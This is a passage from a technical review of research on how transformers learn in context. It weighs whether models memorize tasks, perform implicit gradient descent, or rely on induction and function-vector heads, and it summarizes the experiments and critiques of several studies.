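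The researchers then trained the model on more prompts for the same tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, this favoured memorizing, as one would expect. With 2¹⁵ or more, it brought the model closer to ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. They conclude that a threshold lies between these numbers. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls the behaviour below the threshold retrieval and the behaviour above it true in-context learning. It also says it is still debated whether each layer takes one gradient step.

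A model with too little room to store 32,768 vectors exactly might store approximations, which would also help with new tasks. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each stored vector in the memorizing predictor with a small cloud of possible vectors and choosing the best size for the clouds. The transformer still did better than this predictor on new tasks. It also matched ridge regression on tasks halfway between two training tasks, where a memorizing predictor does badly.

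The threshold rose only moderately with the number of unknowns, from about 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 unknowns to 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible vectors densely grows exponentially. With 10,000 vectors, the model in the study by Garg and colleagues handled new problems with 20 unknowns, even though 10,000 is well below the expected threshold. This may be because their prompts had no noise, and because the threshold marks where extra training stops favouring memorizing, not where a model first does well on new tasks.

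This work shows that the architecture alone doesn't determine which procedure a network uses, because the same network trained on 64 tasks compares the examples with what it has stored and doesn't need to fit a regression. Like the comparisons of predictions in the previous section, however, it doesn't identify the procedure inside the network.

The Bayesian account also explains some of the failures on unfamiliar data. When Hill and colleagues restricted the hidden weights to a subspace, a matching prior gave every vector outside it a probability of zero, which no number of examples can raise. The account doesn't explain the failure on larger targets. With five unknowns, 20 noiseless examples leave only one possible w, and a normal prior allows weights of any size. An ideal Bayesian predictor would have recovered the larger weights, so in that experiment the network approximated the ideal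 only over a limited range.

### How memorizing takes over

Raventós and colleagues followed a smaller, four-layer model during training. Its threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. With few tasks, the model first moved towards ridge regression and later turned back towards memorizing. The time before this turn grew roughly as M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks nearly doubled it. With more than 2¹⁰ tasks, they saw no turn in two million training steps.

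They also averaged the weights of a model trained on unlimited tasks with those of models trained on fewer. The loss hardly rose when the other model had been trained on very many tasks, which suggests that training had led both to the same kind of solution. It rose sharply when the other model had been trained on fewer than 2¹³ tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the shift from generalizing to memorizing as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat training as Bayesian inference over the two predictors. The generalizing predictor is simpler because it stores no tasks, so it dominates early in training. The memorizing predictor has a lower training loss, and this advantage accumulates with every prompt until it outweighs the extra complexity. At any point in training, the model's output should be an average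 of the two predictions, weighted by each predictor's current probability. This account predicted the outputs of trained transformers almost perfectly throughout training, without using the models' weights.

The trade-off fits two other results of Raventós and colleagues. Penalizing large weights during training, which favours simple solutions, lowered the threshold. Making the small model deeper or wider, which gives it more room to store tasks, raised it. But the two studies seem to conflict on very long training. If the advantage of memorizing keeps accumulating, a model above the threshold should eventually turn to memorizing too, but much later. Raventós and colleagues expect the threshold to become sharper with more training, and two million steps may be too few to tell which is right.

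## Language models trained on text: does the gradient-descent account carry over

A language model learns from ordinary text, which seldom contains lists of inputs and outputs. It may therefore use the examples in a prompt differently from a network trained only on regression. Johannes von Oswald wrote in a comment on the Alignment Forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* that he tries to claim an understanding of the mechanism only for the simple problems his team had studied. He was still looking for a way to test the idea in models trained on text.

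*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) makes the stronger claim that GPT models learn from a prompt by implicit fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new examples, which changes its weights.

### Attention rewritten as a change of weights

Their argument starts with a single layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W₀. Training this layer by gradient descent on examples with inputs xᵢ adds

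ΔW = Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ

to W₀, where the error signal eᵢ says how the layer's output for example i should change to lower the loss. For a new input q, the trained layer returns

W₀q + Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢ·q)

and the second term is linear attention with values eᵢ, keys xᵢ and query q.

Dai and colleagues read this in reverse. If we drop the softmax from a real attention head, we can regroup its output as in the introduction, with one part for the tokens of the question and one for the tokens of the examples:

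W₀q + (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q

W₀ is the same kind of sum as the one in brackets, taken over the question's tokens. The examples therefore have the same effect as adding the bracketed sum to W₀. Dai and colleagues call the values vᵢ "meta-gradients" and conclude that the model fine-tunes itself as it processes the prompt.

But this regrouping works for any weights, including random ones. In real gradient descent, eᵢ is zero if the layer already gives the right output for example i. The value vᵢ is the token's vector multiplied by a matrix, and nothing in the algebra connects it to an error. Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights that create this connection for regression. Experiments are needed to find out whether GPT's weights do anything similar.

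### The similarity scores

Dai and colleagues tested two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on six text classification tasks. Four tasks concern sentiment or subjectivity. The other two are classifying news articles by topic (AGNews) and judging whether one statement follows from another (CB). The prompts contained up to 32 examples. They also fine-tuned the models' key and value matrices on the same examples, in the same order, with one step per example. They then measured how much each method changed the model's behavior compared with the original model given no examples.

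| Measure (average over six tasks) | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that the prompt also makes | 86% | 89% | None given |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between the attention scores within the question | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the example tokens | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random attention |

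The high scores in the first row are limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because a method that is right almost everywhere will also be right on most of the questions that fine-tuning corrects, however it works. Prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task. On SST2, a sentiment task, the smaller model got 92.7 per cent right with examples in the prompt and 73.9 per cent after fine-tuning. The cosines in the second row correspond to angles of nearly 80 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation.

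Dai and colleagues also added a running average of earlier values to attention, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. In a model with 350 million parameters, this raised average accuracy on six tasks from 51.9 to 54.7 per cent. They take this as further support for the analogy. But as they note, the change also gives recent tokens more weight, which is known to help language models, so accuracy could have improved even if the analogy is wrong.

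### Untrained models get similar scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, repeated the comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to length 1 before calculating the changes. Suppose z is the output without examples, and two unrelated random changes r and r′ are each √3 times as long as z. The new outputs are then twice as long as z, and after scaling, the two changes point in the directions

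r − z and r′ − z

Both contain −z, so their cosine is 1/4 even though the original changes have nothing in common. That is higher than either average in the table. Without the scaling, the average score for this model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

The attention scores had a related problem, because they mostly measured what neither method had changed. Deutch and colleagues compared the changes instead. They then ran both corrected measures on models that had never learned any language. The next table shows their results averaged over five of the six tasks.

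| Model | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and layer normalisation, the rest random | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

An untrained model can't learn from examples in its prompt, so its similarity to fine-tuning can't come from a learned algorithm. This undermines the evidence from attention outputs. It weakens the evidence from attention scores less, because the trained model did better than the untrained one on average, although most of that advantage comes from a single task.

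Deutch and colleagues also point out that each layer's output in a forward pass depends only on the layers below it, whereas the layer's gradient in ordinary fine-tuning also depends on the layers above. They therefore tried a variant called layer-causal gradient descent, which predicts the next token directly from each layer's output and updates only that layer to improve the prediction.

Across all six tasks, this raised average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention scores, though both fell on AGNews. The researchers warn that the variant also produces much larger gradients, which might explain some of the gain. The variant also doesn't closely approximate ordinary fine-tuning, since the cosine similarity between the changes the two procedures make is mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

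### The order of the examples

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes the claim that some transformer weights carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that any model trained on text does so on any task. The work on regression supports only the first claim, because it uses weights set by hand or networks trained specifically to learn from examples.

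They also object that the hand-set weights are unrealistic. With embeddings as large as those of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, the hand-set key and query matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, while LLaMA's real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This objection is weak, because rotating the embedding space would fill the hand-set matrices with nonzero numbers without changing what the layer computes.

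Their argument about order is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten different orders and measured how much its next-token probabilities varied. They varied much more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model had trained on them, even with stochastic gradient descent and Adam, two training methods that are sensitive to order. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern.

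Deutch and colleagues reply that Dai and colleagues trained on one example at a time, so order mattered there too. Shen and colleagues' results for stochastic gradient descent only partly answer this. They made up to 200 passes through the examples and found that the effect of order faded as training continued, whereas Dai and colleagues made one pass.

Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens under prompting and fine-tuning on four text tasks, with one to eight examples. Prompting and fine-tuning overlapped less than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But most pairs of fine-tuned models that differed in learning rate and training time also had little overlap, so low overlap does not by itself rule out gradient descent.

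After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the four tasks was between 36 and 49 per cent. It needed 512 examples to reach 65 to 75 per cent, comparable to its accuracy with a few examples in the prompt. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model identifies the task from the prompt and then uses what it has already learned about that task.

### An exact identity and its limits

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a weight change that keeps the softmax and is exact. It concerns the feed-forward network, or MLP, that follows attention in each block. Let a be the attention output for a query on its own, a′ the output for the same query after the prompt's examples, and W the first weight matrix of the MLP. The change is

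ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

Applying the new matrix to the old output gives

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′

so the block without the examples now produces exactly what it produced with them. If W is the identity matrix, a is (2, 0) and a′ is (2, 1), then ΔW has a single nonzero entry, 0.5, and turns (2, 0) into (2, 1). The change always has rank one, meaning that it is the product of one column and one row, and it is the smallest change that works.

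The identity holds for any two vectors, provided that a isn't zero, so it also holds for untrained models and for prompts that contain no task, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge. The change ΔW also depends on the query, because a and a′ do, whereas fine-tuning makes one change for all queries.

Adding the context one token at a time produces a sequence of weight matrices, and Dherin and colleagues show that each change from one matrix to the next has the form of a gradient step. They also explain that this proves little, because any change in the weights is a gradient step on some loss, and that loss need not measure performance on anything. For example, if a single weight goes from 3 to 5 and then to −1, with a step size of 1, the first change is a gradient step on the loss −2w and the second is a gradient step on the loss 6w.

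Evidence for gradient descent would have to show that the weight changes follow the gradient of a task loss, meaning one that the task fixes in advance. With squared error, an example that the model already predicts correctly should contribute nothing to the weight changes. Dherin and colleagues derive the least-squares gradient, but only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, much like those of von Oswald and colleagues. For softmax attention, they report that the implicit weight changes closely track fine-tuning in transformers trained on linear functions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the identity, tests it on a five-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and leaves models trained on language to future work.

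### Induction heads and function vectors

Other researchers have looked for the parts of a language model that in-context learning depends on. One candidate is the induction head, introduced earlier as a mechanism for continuing repeated text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that, in both small and large models, these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in copying repeated text.

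Another candidate is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). Roee Hendel and colleagues reported a similar finding at about the same time. To make a function vector, researchers average the output of certain attention heads over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. When they add this average to the model's vectors as it processes a prompt without examples, the model performs the task. Because the average covers many different questions, it can't simply contain the answer to the new one. In GPT-J, the heads with the largest effect attend mostly to the outputs of the examples, and some of them don't behave like induction heads on repeated random text.

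In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two candidates, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token it should copy. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers among the examples in a prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from intact prompts, and measured how far this restored the right answer.

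In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent on both measures. But heads that scored high on one usually scored fairly high on the other too, so removing induction heads can also remove some of the function-vector mechanism. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest heads of one kind while keeping the top 2 per cent of the other. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average across tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 text tasks with ten examples per prompt.

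Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. The gap between function-vector heads and induction heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two mattered about equally.

Much of the conflict with the earlier work comes from what the researchers measured. The case for induction heads relied on how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Induction heads therefore seem to help a model use a long text, while function-vector heads help it follow examples of a task. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads earlier in training, and that the reverse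 never happened. They speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn function-vector heads.

These experiments show which heads a model needs but not how they compute the vector, so they don't strictly rule out something like gradient descent on the examples. However, a vector for "capital of" only has to select knowledge the model already has, which requires no fitting.

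### A small subspace near the output

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, asked how many dimensions this information takes up. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts that each contained 12 examples of one of 34 factual relations, such as country and capital. They made corrupted versions in which the examples no longer showed a consistent relation. At layer 30 of 32, they picked out the directions that varied most closely with the correct outputs, which gave a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096. They then copied parts of the model's state from the intact prompt into the corrupted run.

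| What they copied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% |
| The whole vector | 65.5% |
| (Intact prompt, for comparison) | 66.0% |

When the researchers copied the subspace from a prompt about another relation, the model followed that relation instead in 58.8 per cent of cases, compared with 2.3 per cent for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3 per cent for one taken from an unrelated task. Results were similar with Qwen2.5-7B and with a word-translation task.

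This is good causal evidence that the information is compact, but the information may not be only about the task. This close to the output, the model may already have worked out the answer, in which case copying its state would transfer the answer along with the relation. The size of the subspace also suggests this. Labels for 34 relations can account for at most 34 directions, so a subspace of about 70 dimensions must also reflect differences between answers within a relation. Function vectors avoid this problem because they average over many questions.

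### Recognising a known task and fitting a new one

Tang and colleagues motivate their experiment with a theorem about ridge regression in which the hidden weights lie in a small subspace. They are explicit that the theorem doesn't establish how a transformer works inside. Theory about one kind of problem alongside experiments on another is common in this literature:

| Study | Theory | Experiments |
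|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Linear attention with any weights | Text classification |
| Shen and colleagues | Order of examples, for any task | Text classification |
| Deutch and colleagues | Flaws in the similarity measures | Text classification |
| Dherin and colleagues | Any block of attention and MLP | Linear functions |
| Yin and Steinhardt | None | Various text tasks |
| Tang and colleagues | Linear regression | Factual relations and translation |

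Each regression prompt uses new weights, which the network has to estimate. In most of the text tasks, the model could already tell a good review from a bad one or name the capital of France, and the examples only had to indicate which task to do. A model could therefore use function vectors for the text tasks and still use something like gradient descent for regression.

The claim that in-context learning is implicit fine-tuning has little support left for familiar text tasks, since the algebra behind it holds for any weights and its best-known similarity score is no higher for a trained model than for an untrained one. The question is still open for unfamiliar tasks, since none of the six studies gave a model trained on text a regression problem to solve from its prompt, and the largest model they tested has 8 billion parameters.
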